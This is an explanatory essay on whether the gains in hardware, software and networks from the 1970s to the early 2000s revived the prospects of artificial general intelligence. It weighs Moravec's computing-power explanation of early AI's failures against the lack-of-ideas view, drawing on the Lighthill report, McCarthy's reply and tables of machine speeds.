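# Hardware and software gains since the 1970s and whether they revive the prospects of artificial general intelligence

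## What early AI failed to do, and the dispute over why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and solve problems across many domains, as people can. Researchers first tried to build one in the 1950s, and by the early 1970s they had not succeeded. Over the next thirty years, computers became many thousands of times more powerful, programs improved and networks spread across the world. Whether those gains put AGI back within reach depends on why the first attempts failed. More powerful computers should help if the early machines were not powerful enough, but not if nobody knew what to program.

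AI researchers aimed for general intelligence from the start. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field took its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and some attendees soon predicted when this would happen. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", as Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* recounts. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

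The field mostly produced narrow AI instead. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, use that term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original AI, with the "G" added later to distinguish it from the specialised work that had taken over the label.

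### What the programs could do

Most early researchers worked on symbolic AI, which used hand-written rules, logic and search to work with symbols that stood for things such as chess pieces, towns or theorems. A smaller group worked on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the pioneering neural network, called the perceptron, in which 400 light sensors sent signals to about 1,000 artificial neurons.

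The two approaches use computing power differently. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters (in a neural network, the connection strengths), and inference is the computation that runs the finished model. A typical symbolic program involved almost no training because people entered its knowledge by hand, so nearly all of its computation went into running it.

The first symbolic successes came quickly. In August 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, taken from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A year later they began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they meant to apply one method to many kinds of task. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, illustrate the method with a journey from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The program finds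 the most important difference between the present state and the goal, here more than 2,000 miles, and picks the action that best reduces it, which is to take a flight. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so the program treats each of these as a new problem and works on it in the same way.

GPS solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs, and letter sums such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. Pennachin and Goertzel do not count these as general problems because the program learned nothing from them. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that a programmer had to set up each problem for GPS by deciding which facts and actions mattered, which is often the hard part of solving a problem. Newell's team also had to give up their preferred version of their programming language because it would not fit on machines with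 4,000 words of memory.

The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) gives the fullest account of where such programs stood by 1972. It contains a survey by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill and replies from four researchers. The program that impressed him most was SHRDLU, by Terry Winograd of MIT, which held a conversation in English about blocks on a simulated table top. It stacked blocks on command, queried orders that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. Yet it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to keep up a slow conversation about a few blocks. The table top was also small enough for the program to resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about it, and nobody could expect that method to work for the world at large.

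Other areas of AI had a worse record. Machine translation had absorbed enormous sums "with very little useful result", and old and new kinds of grammar had failed equally. Programs that learned to recognise spoken words could handle only about ten of them. Robots with cameras used large amounts of computer time to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background. Chess programs played about as well as a decent member of an English county club. In nearly all of this work, according to Lighthill, programs did well when their designers had built in a lot of human knowledge about one small domain, and badly when the designers had aimed at generality.

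### Combinatorial explosion

He singled out combinatorial explosion as the general cause. The number of possibilities a search must examine grows exponentially as a problem gets larger.

Engineers of the time would have rated a computer that does a million steps a second at 1 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a rough measure of speed that stayed in use until about 2000. (More recent work counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measures speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second.) Suppose such a computer faces a problem with ten choices at every move and, generously, that it can check a complete sequence of moves in a single step. It can then check all 10⁵ five-move plans in a tenth of a second, but checking all 10²⁰ twenty-move plans would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3.2 million years.

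A machine a thousand times faster would still take 3,200 years to solve the twenty-move problem. In a fixed time *T*, a machine doing *S* steps a second can search to a depth of log₁₀(*S* × *T*) moves, so multiplying *S* by 1,000 adds only three moves, for example raising the depth from five to eight.

People who think early AI lacked ideas can argue that a better idea helps far more than a faster machine. If the original slow machine had a rule of thumb that discarded seven of the ten choices at each move, the twenty-move problem would shrink to 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion, which the machine could check in 58 minutes. Researchers called such a rule a heuristic, and finding good ones takes insight.

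But the same arithmetic also supports the case for faster hardware. Computer speed has grown exponentially, so programs can keep searching further ahead, and three more moves may be enough to make a useless program useful. A rule that reliably rules out seven choices in ten also depends on knowledge, which takes memory and time to store and consult. And the calculation applies only to exhaustive search. Recognising a face or a spoken word may not be a problem of that kind, and if it isn't, a thousandfold gain in speed could be worth much more than three moves.

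In the 1970s, researchers began to describe the difficulty formally using the new theory of computational complexity. Many key problems in planning, learning and reasoning turned out to be NP-complete or harder, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The theory didn't rule out methods that work on many cases and fail on others, and AI researchers had to rely on those.

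### The Lighthill report and the replies to it

Lighthill wrote his survey for the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science. He worked in fluid dynamics, had no background in AI, and spent about two months on the survey. He sorted the field into three parts. He thought two of them, advanced automation and the computer modelling of brains and minds, had respectable if disappointing records. He judged the third a failure. This was the building of robots and general-purpose programs, which he called the "bridge" between the other two. A general problem-solving program seemed to him "as remote as ever". He reported that many who had studied the work thought nobody would build one able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, a forecast that proved correct.

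Lighthill's report supports both explanations for early AI's failures, inadequate machines and inadequate ideas. In theorem proving, he wrote, the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power", which supports the view that the field needed better ideas. But he also listed limited computer power among the reasons researchers kept to chessboards and table tops, and his remarks on SHRDLU describe a program at the limit of what its hardware could run.

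Lighthill's independence is open to doubt. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through his papers and found that the council had steered him before he began. Money for hardware was part of the background, because both main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted to buy expensive American computers (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). This does not make Lighthill's list of failures wrong, and people in the field conceded much of it. But it suggests why Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, responded partly by pleading for adequate computers. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

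John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop and now ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, defended the field on different grounds. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that Lighthill's three boxes left no room for AI's real subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to limit it. In chess, experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than judging the final positions. He thought the field most lacked a good way to represent knowledge of the world inside a program, and that until it had one, programs could not make much progress in acquiring knowledge for themselves.

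McCarthy also criticised his fellow AI researchers. He wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published predictions based on the belief that any knowledge would fit their scheme, and had been mistaken. He does not blame slow computers anywhere in the review. In the most prominent defence of early AI, he thus in effect admitted that the field still lacked the ideas it needed.

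### The cuts, and how deep they went

Funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, and no major new programme began until after a review in 1982.

The American cuts had several causes. Funding for machine translation had already disappeared after a damning official report in 1966. Most other AI money came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in the early 1970s. From 1971 the agency spent $3 million a year on a five-year programme to build a machine that could understand continuous speech. One resulting system came close to the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary and may have passed it, but people disagreed about the tests, and the agency dropped the planned second phase. Congress also told the military to fund only research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the decisive law to 1969,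 while Communications of the ACM cites 1973 legislation aimed at ARPA in particular. Lighthill's criticisms also prompted an American review, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics.

Popular accounts such as the encyclopedia article *AI winter* treat these events as a general collapse lasting from 1974 to 1980, but there is little evidence of one outside Britain. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", though it came with more reports to write and more results to show. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, but growth that fast is strong evidence that the field was not dying. The failures on Lighthill's list also came before the cuts of the 1970s, so a lack of grants cannot have caused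 them.

### The turn to specialised systems

The goal did change. If programs worked when people gave them knowledge of one domain, it made sense to choose a domain where that knowledge was worth money. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in 1965, applied this approach to chemistry, working out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It took almost ten years to develop and rivalled expert chemists for some classes of compound. MYCIN did something similar for blood infections, and XCON configured orders for computers. By the early 1980s such "expert systems" were a business. In 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a programme that included them, and federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

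These systems were narrow by design, and a small change in knowledge or practice could put many of them out of date, a fault McCarthy called brittleness. The market crashed in the late 1980s, which IEEE Spectrum attributes to the systems' need for specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. By then few researchers were working on general intelligence, and those who still cared about it disagreed over why earlier attempts had failed.

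On the resource view, early AI failed mainly because its computers were too weak and it had too little data. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best-known advocate of this view.

On the ideas view, early AI failed mainly because nobody knew how to program intelligence. Faster machines alone would therefore not help.

Between about 2002 and 2007, the founders of AGI research took up AI's original aim again. They held that machines were now good enough and that the task was to find the right design.

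## How computers, programming tools and networks grew from the early 1970s to the early 2000s

Nobody in this dispute denies that computers improved enormously between the early 1970s and the early 2000s. They improved by a factor of thousands on some measures and millions on others.

Most of the evidence comes from two lists of machines. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists the price, memory and speed of about 150 machines, ending with home computers of 1997. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices up to 2006. The fastest machine of 2002 was the Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling computer in Yokohama. It reached 35.86 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, a test of solving a large system of linear equations (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*).

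| | About 1972 | About 1987 | About 2002 | Growth, 1972–2002 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 26 MIPS (CDC 7600) | 824 MIPS (Cray-2) | about 114 million MIPS (Earth Simulator, converted) | 4.4 million | 16 months |
| Speed per $1,000, at 1997 prices | 0.0017 MIPS | 0.61 MIPS | about 2,100 MIPS (extrapolated) | 1.3 million | 18 months |
| Memory of the fastest machine | 8 MB | 1,950 MB | 10 million MB | 1.25 million | 18 months |
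| Large disk unit | 100 MB | 7,500 MB | 200,000 MB | 2,000 | 33 months |
| Transistors on a processor chip | 3,500 | 275,000 | 55 million | 16,000 | 26 months |
| Hosts on the ARPANET or Internet | 31 | 28,174 | 147 million | 4.8 million | 16 months |

The CDC 7600 dates from 1969 and the Cray-2 from 1985, but each was still the fastest machine on Moravec's list at the date shown. The memory figure for 2002 comes from eWeek. The disks are an IBM 3330 pack, an IBM 3380K cabinet and a single desktop drive. The row understates the gain because the desktop drive was the size of a paperback and cost a tiny fraction of what the other two did. The chips are Intel's 8008, 80386 and Pentium 4. A host is a computer connected to the network. The last two host counts come from *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) and *Internet Statistics* (Tehan, 2003).

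### Working out a doubling time

Figures from Moravec and Nordhaus imply that computing speed per dollar doubled about every 18 months between 1972 and 2002. Moravec's best value for 1972 is a Honeywell minicomputer that gave 0.00166 MIPS per $1,000, and his list ends in 1997 with a home computer that gave 119. Nordhaus found that the price of computing fell by 57.5 per cent a year between 1990 and 2002. This is a logarithmic rate, so five more years multiply the 1997 figure by *e*^(0.575 × 5), or 17.7, which gives about 2,100 MIPS per $1,000 in 2002. That is 1.27 million times the 1972 figure. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of this growth factor, or 20.3, and dividing 30 years by 20.3 gives a doubling time of 1.48 years.

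The growth factor is much less certain than the doubling time. A Prime minicomputer of 1973 gave almost eight times as much speed per dollar as the Honeywell. Starting from it would cut the growth factor from 1.3 million to about 170,000 but lengthen the doubling time only to 20 months. Nordhaus avoids this problem by fitting a trend through all his machines instead of picking two. He gets a logarithmic growth rate of 50.7 per cent a year for 1969 to 2005, which means the price of computing fell by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, speed per dollar doubles every 16 months and grows about four-million-fold in thirty years.

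The official American price index for computers fell much more slowly, by 19 to 23 per cent a year over nearly the same period, which implies a thirty-year gain of between 270-fold and a thousandfold. Nordhaus attributes part of the gap to the fact that a computer's price covers more than its processor. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell desktop, and the disk drives, ports, case and software were not getting cheaper nearly as fast. The official indexes also tracked component prices and did not measure performance directly. Nordhaus's figure is the relevant one for running a program that needs a great deal of computation.

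The growth was also uneven. Nordhaus estimates that the fall in prices slowed to 22 per cent a year in the 1970s, for reasons he could not establish, and reached 74 per cent a year in the decade after 1985. Moravec estimates that the doubling time shrank from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s. Speed per dollar in the table rose about 370-fold in the first fifteen years and 3,500-fold in the next fifteen. Judgements made in 1987 about what faster machines could do for AI therefore came before most of the increase.

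People used much of the gain to get cheaper computers and more of them, so the machine on a researcher's desk sped up by far less than a million times. Nordhaus's median machine of 2000 to 2006 was about 11,000 times as fast as his median machine of the 1970s and had 4,000 times the memory. Moravec argues that AI laboratories did not benefit from even this growth until about 1990.

### Why MIPS and FLOP/s do not compare exactly

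MIPS measures millions of instructions per second, but instructions differ in how much work they do. Some processors had 200 to 400 different instructions, including elaborate ones, while others had 30 to 50 simple ones and needed several of them to do the work of one elaborate instruction. The work done per instruction also depends on word length. A machine that handles 16 bits at a time needs at least two additions to add a pair of 32-bit numbers, so at 2 MIPS it would add them no faster than a 32-bit machine at 1 MIPS.

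FLOP/s has a different fault because it measures only arithmetic on decimal numbers. Weather models consist almost entirely of such arithmetic, but a symbolic program that searches through moves or matches logical formulas hardly uses it and would gain little from a machine built to do it quickly. A computer without special circuits for decimals may also need dozens of ordinary instructions to carry out one FLOP.

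Any conversion between the two units is therefore a convention. Nordhaus rates a 1-MIPS machine at about 150 million times the speed of a person with pencil and paper, and one FLOP/s at roughly 475 times. By this measure, a million FLOP/s equals about 3.2 MIPS, so the table lists the Earth Simulator at 114 million MIPS. Counting one FLOP as one instruction would give 36 million. Over thirty years, this threefold difference changes the doubling time only from 16 months to 18, but it would matter much more to a claim that a machine had reached a particular level of power.

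Benchmarks, which time a machine on a set of standard tasks, avoid part of the problem. Moravec used several for his recent machines and found that their results usually agreed within a factor of two. But benchmarks can still give different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 38 per cent a year and the other by 24 per cent, and the organisations that ran them could not explain the difference.

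Rated speeds are most misleading for machines with many processors or special circuits, because they apply only to problems that suit those machines. Moravec estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen ways of arranging the work but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent so long passing data to each other. The 2002 entry for the fastest machine calls for the same caution, since the Earth Simulator reached its speed with 5,120 processors on a problem that divides up well.

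### Programming tools

All these figures exclude software. Nordhaus notes that his index includes neither the cost of better programming tools nor the productivity they added. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation, are a separate gain. No one has a comparable series for programming tools, but one can still describe the kind of labour each tool saved.

High-level languages saved the most work by reducing the need to rewrite programs for new machines. A programmer writes in something closer to algebra or English, and a compiler translates it into the instructions of a particular machine, so the program can still be used when that machine is replaced. Lottor wrote his program for counting Internet hosts in assembler, in which each line corresponds to one instruction of one kind of processor, and ran it on a DECsystem-20. By 1992 the data had almost outgrown what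 that machine could address, the hardware was wearing out, and he needed to write a new version for a modern computer.

High-level languages existed before 1972. Fortran dates from 1954, and McCarthy designed Lisp in the late 1950s. Lisp reclaimed unused memory automatically, so AI researchers were spared that tedious and error-prone job early on. C, from the early 1970s, ran fast enough for people to write whole operating systems in it. In the 1990s, Java and Python brought conveniences like Lisp's to programmers everywhere.

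Compilers also got better at producing fast code, so programmers had less tuning to do by hand. But compilers took time to mature for each new computer design, and Moravec blames this for much wasted effort in robotics. Groups kept building cheap special-purpose computers for vision, but they took about five years to make the hardware and compilers usable, by which time an ordinary computer could do the work for less. Faster computers also saved labour. On a 1-MIPS machine, Moravec writes, the best results came from programs crafted by hand to waste nothing. With a hundred times the speed, a programmer could accept some waste or let a learning program adjust the details.

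Operating systems took over managing memory, disks and users. Virtual memory, which moves data between memory and disk automatically, allowed programs to be larger than the machine's memory. Later researchers seldom had to trim their tools to fit the machine, as Newell's team had. Unix, rewritten in C at Bell Labs in 1973, spread to machines from many manufacturers, so a laboratory could change supplier and keep most of its programs.

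Shared libraries saved programmers from writing and checking routine code themselves. The original Linpack, released in 1979, was a collection of programs for solving linear equations, and it later gave rise to the supercomputer test. Numerical routines are easy to get subtly wrong, and libraries let researchers use ones that specialists had already tested. This helped some kinds of AI more than others. Training a neural network is mostly arithmetic on large tables of numbers, the work such libraries do best, but researchers trying to give programs common sense had no equivalent library to use.

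Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, change and copy the code, so users did not have to pay a fee or wait for a supplier to fix a fault. By the early 2000s its use had spread well beyond hobbyists. InternetNews reported that in August 2002 the open-source web server Apache had a 63.5 per cent share in a survey of about 36 million web sites.

A researcher with these tools could test an idea sooner and drop a bad one after less work. On the ideas view, this help was real but limited, because the tools did not help researchers choose which ideas to test.

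### What networks added

In 1971 the ARPANET, the research network funded by ARPA, had only 15 sites and 23 hosts, according to *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (Zakon, 1997). The sites included MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, so the leading American AI laboratories were connected almost from the beginning. The network's later growth connected them to many more people and institutions.

The host counts are approximate. Lottor regarded his as minimums, because some sites refused his program's requests and others never registered their machines. By July 1997 the survey could read the listings of only 75 per cent of the domains it found, and the organisers changed their method in January 1998. ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* says that counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. But even if the 1987 count missed half the machines, the doubling time from 1987 to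 2002 would be only about a month longer. Growth continued more slowly after 2002, and InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* gives 317.6 million hosts for January 2005.

Networks let people pool machines. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks over holidays when their owners were away. Thirty machines running for three weeks do as much as one machine running for 21 months, if the work splits into parts that seldom need to exchange data. He found this impractical for controlling a robot, because colleagues complained that their borrowed computers had slowed down. By 2002 people were building supercomputers on the same principle. In TOP500's *November 2002* (2002), the fifth-ranked machine is a cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that has 2,304 Intel Xeon processors and runs the open-source system Linux. Such pooling was cheap. Nordhaus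 calculates that a standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

Networks also let researchers share code. In the early 1970s, a group outside the few connected laboratories usually had to get a program on tape, if its developers would send one, or rebuild it from a published description. The unexplained results that McCarthy complained of were a more serious problem when readers could not get the programs either. By 2002, a researcher could download the code and run it the same day to check a claim or build on earlier work.

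The last addition was data, and the way researchers obtained it changed. For a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, researchers collected hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers, whom they rewarded with pizza and ice cream. The web gave researchers text and pictures that people had already produced for other purposes.

Estimates of the web's size depend on what is counted. O'Neill, Lavoie and Bennett (2003), in *Trends in the Evolution of the Public Web*, sampled one in a thousand possible Internet addresses for OCLC, a library cooperative. For June 2002 they estimated 3.08 million public sites with about 1.4 billion pages. At 10 to 20 kilobytes a page, that is 14 to 28 terabytes, or the equivalent of 14 to 28 million plain-text books. Harvard's library held just under 15 million volumes at the time. Google had indexed more pages, almost 2.5 billion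 by December 2002, according to Caslon, and by February 2004 its collection included 880 million images. Tehan also cites an estimate of 7,500 terabytes for the databases behind web pages, which search engines could not reach.

The comparison with books overstates how much text the web held, as O'Neill and his colleagues acknowledge. Much of each page was formatting code, and an earlier estimate that counted only plain text came to 1.5 million books. Nearly three-quarters of the sites were in English. A laboratory could have stored all 14 to 28 terabytes on 70 to 140 of the largest desktop drives of 2002, but would have needed at least 140,000 of the disk packs available in 1972.

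Very little of this material came with a description that a program could rely on. O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.7 per cent of public home pages in 2002 used Dublin Core, the leading formal scheme for labelling what a document is about. Programs would have to learn from the raw text and pictures unless people labelled the material first.

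## The case that AI lacked computing power

In the early 1970s, Moravec came to believe that AI lacked computing power. He was a student at Stanford, trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions, and the laboratory's PDP-10, the standard machine in AI at the time, was far too slow to do this in real time. His adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

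Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than a human brain. He reached that figure both by comparing computer vision with human vision and by comparing how fast neurons and computers change state. In the vision comparison, a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a picture of a million points, while the eye handles ten such pictures a second and the brain applies many filters to each.

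Most programmers had even less computing power. Several people shared each machine, which Moravec estimated left each of them with a tenth of its power. Writing in a high-level language reduced that by another factor of ten, and so did running the program under an interpreter, which translates it piece by piece as it runs. A researcher using interpreted Lisp therefore had about a thousandth of the machine's power, and the whole machine had only a millionth of the brain's.

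### Engines before aerodynamics

Moravec compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly, but early builders such as Samuel Langley, who used steam engines, had too little power for the weight they were trying to lift. With a strong enough engine, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly. He thought the details of lift and turbulence were easiest to work out once people had bad aeroplanes to experiment with.

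He thought AI researchers were working in the opposite order. They already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems, but no machine could run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. On faster machines they could run competing methods side by side and learn from the results. They would also have better compilers and mathematical software, which would help them write the next round of programs.

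The comparison suits some problems better than others, and Moravec's argument is strongest for vision, which he worked on. The time needed to filter a picture grows in proportion to the number of points in it, and a machine a million times faster would do the 160-second job in 160 microseconds. The same gain would cut an exhaustive search of the twenty-move problem from 3.2 million years to 3.2 years, which is still too slow for a robot.

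Moravec gave two reasons why so few of his colleagues had reached the same conclusion. He said that in AI's early days many people suspected their machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. When that didn't happen, they stopped talking about the problem, partly because they couldn't fix it and partly because they feared that funders would write AI off as impractical. He also blamed snobbery, saying that influential people in the field wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with a few deep laws to discover, and looked down on anyone who called it a matter of engineering and scale. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had tried to find the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

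### Intelligence evolved more than once

Moravec also argued that intelligence need not be extremely hard to design, since evolution, which has no foresight, had produced it several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Octopuses evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently. In a Jacques Cousteau film, an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl and goes back to its lair several times, then comes straight out, wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

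The common ancestor of birds and mammals was a reptile that lived about 300 million years ago. Crows can recognize the number of things in a group of up to seven without counting, while people can do this for up to three or four. Birds do their most advanced learning in parts of the forebrain that mammals do not have. Moravec added whales, dolphins and elephants, which are much more closely related to us than birds are but evolved their large brains independently.

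Several independent cases of intelligence are much better evidence of how easily it arises than one case is. The human case alone is weak evidence, because only an intelligent species could ask the question. The octopus case doesn't have this problem, because we could ask whether or not octopuses existed. But the animal cases mostly concern perception, learning and simple problem-solving, so they don't show how hard it is for other mental abilities to evolve. Moravec thought dolphins might also be as good as people at language, though he relied on many anecdotes and a few controlled experiments.

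Moravec also explained how evolution, a blind process, could succeed in the time available. Designing a complex thing in stages is much faster than trying every combination of parts at once, which leads to a combinatorial explosion. For a device with twenty parts and ten options for each, trying every combination would take 10²⁰ trials. Perfecting four sub-assemblies of five parts each would take only 4 × 10⁵, plus some more to fit them together. Evolution built in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to animals, and Moravec expected engineers to do the same.

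Building a mind from sub-assemblies is a good reply to the combinatorial explosion if each sub-assembly can be tested separately. In evolution, each stage was tested because it had to keep an animal alive. AI researchers did not agree on what the sub-assemblies of a mind were, and according to the view that AI lacked ideas rather than computing power, this disagreement was their main obstacle.

### The ten-year forecast

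Moravec expected the gap to close by about 1986. He based his estimate on the LSI-11, a small computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). With extra memory it cost about $1,000, and he rated it somewhat below DEC's PDP-10. He roughly estimated that a million of them would match a brain. In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand, so the price had to fall a thousandfold for that sum to buy a million.

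The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall in the first five years, because manufacturers were about to put enormous numbers of microprocessors in cars, stoves and washing machines. He assumed the usual tenfold fall for the next five years. He devoted much of the essay to a way of wiring the processors together so that any one could send a message to any other.

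Computers got cheaper much more slowly than that. On Moravec's 1998 list of machines, the best value in 1976 was the Cray-1 supercomputer, and the best in 1986 was a $500 personal computer. Speed per dollar rose about 120-fold between them, adjusted for inflation. A million dollars in 1986 would have bought 2,000 of those personal computers, with a combined speed of about 1,070 MIPS. A million PDP-10s would have given about 655,000 MIPS, so his prediction was too high by a factor of roughly 600. Much of the error was in his starting figures. If a $1,000 LSI-11 had really been nearly as fast as a PDP-10, it would have offered thirty or forty times the speed per dollar of any 1976 machine on the 1998 list.

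In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how the date slipped. When he first wrote up the idea in 1974, he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. (The 1976 essay has no such condition and puts the price of the hardware at a million dollars.) By the end of the 1970s he could see that no such programme was coming, so he assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories and a date about twenty years off. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he looked instead for the year when an ordinary researcher could afford the machine, which gave him 2020 or 2030.

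He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, from about a trillion operations a second in 1974 to 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS, by the late 1990s. If computers double in power every year, a hundredfold increase in the target delays the forecast by only about seven years, so the later forecast could remain plausible despite an error that would have invalidated the first. Bostrom (1998) also forecast from hardware in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the progress of computers and made a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century.

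### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1998 essay, Moravec explained why decades of faster computers had done so little for AI. He wrote that computing in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS in both years.

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Many used the IBM 704, which ran the first full chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel's program learned to evaluate positions. The early reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, but the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in 1957 and the American government did not want another surprise, so it continued to fund AI at a moderate level. This funding paid for mid-sized machines such as DEC's PDP-1 and PDP-6.

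Military funding shrank around 1970, and laboratories kept using PDP-10s for almost the whole decade. Stanford got a somewhat faster model, the KL-10, in the late 1970s, but only because DEC gave it one in return for help with the design. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups now shared it, and many of them bought DEC's VAX. By the mid-1980s, individual researchers had workstations such as the Sun-3 and no longer had to wait for a shared machine.

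The table sets these computers beside the fastest one on Moravec's list at about the same date. He uses rounder figures in his text.

| In use | Typical AI machine | Price when new | MIPS | Fastest machine on the list | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 (1955) | $2 million | 0.05 | Whirlwind (1955), 0.07 MIPS | 1.3 |
| 1960s | PDP-6 (1964) | $300,000 | 0.17 | CDC 6600 (1964), 8.8 MIPS | 52 |
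| 1970s | PDP-10 (1968) | $500,000 | 0.66 | CDC 7600 (1969), 26 MIPS | 39 |
| Early 1980s | VAX 11/780 (1977) | $200,000 | 1.0 | Cray-1 (1976), 150 MIPS | 150 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 (1986) | $10,000 | 2.1 | Cray-2 (1985), 824 MIPS | 400 |

Moravec exaggerates a little. AI's machines became about twelve times faster from the PDP-6 to the Sun-3. A Sun-3 also served only one person, so if ten people shared a PDP-10, a researcher with a Sun-3 had about thirty times as much computing power as each of them. His figure of 100,000 is right only for speed per dollar, since the fastest machine listed for 1985 was about 2,500 times faster than the fastest for 1959. But the last column supports his main point, because AI researchers had some of the fastest computers in the world at the start of the period and used machines 400 times slower than the best by the end.

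The price column shows that the gains went into cheaper machines. By 1990 a 1 MIPS machine cost $1,000, and lowering the price further offered little benefit. After that, the gains went into speed. The power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, so it grew far more in eight years than in the previous thirty.

### What the extra power made possible

If a lack of computing power had been holding AI back, new abilities should have appeared as computers became more powerful. Moravec thought this had happened, and he used thirty years of robot vision research to work out how much computing power each ability required.

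| MIPS | What a vision program can do | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or white spot on a mottled background | Early experiments |
| 10 | Follow complicated grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Follow fairly unpredictable things such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 | Sense roughly how a space is laid out in three dimensions | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
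| 10,000 | Find solid objects in clutter | Programs that did it at 10 MIPS in about an hour |

The bottom row is the best evidence for the resource view, because the method already worked. A program that takes an hour to find a part in a bin at 10 MIPS would take less than four seconds at 10,000 MIPS, with no new ideas required.

The other rows are harder to interpret, because programs changed along with the machines. In Moravec's own example of reading printed text, good programs at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, recognised letters with hand-built detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Faster machines made these learning programs practical, but people still had to devise them.

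Faster computers also helped automated reasoning. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that Herbert Robbins had posed and mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, longer than most people would have waited.

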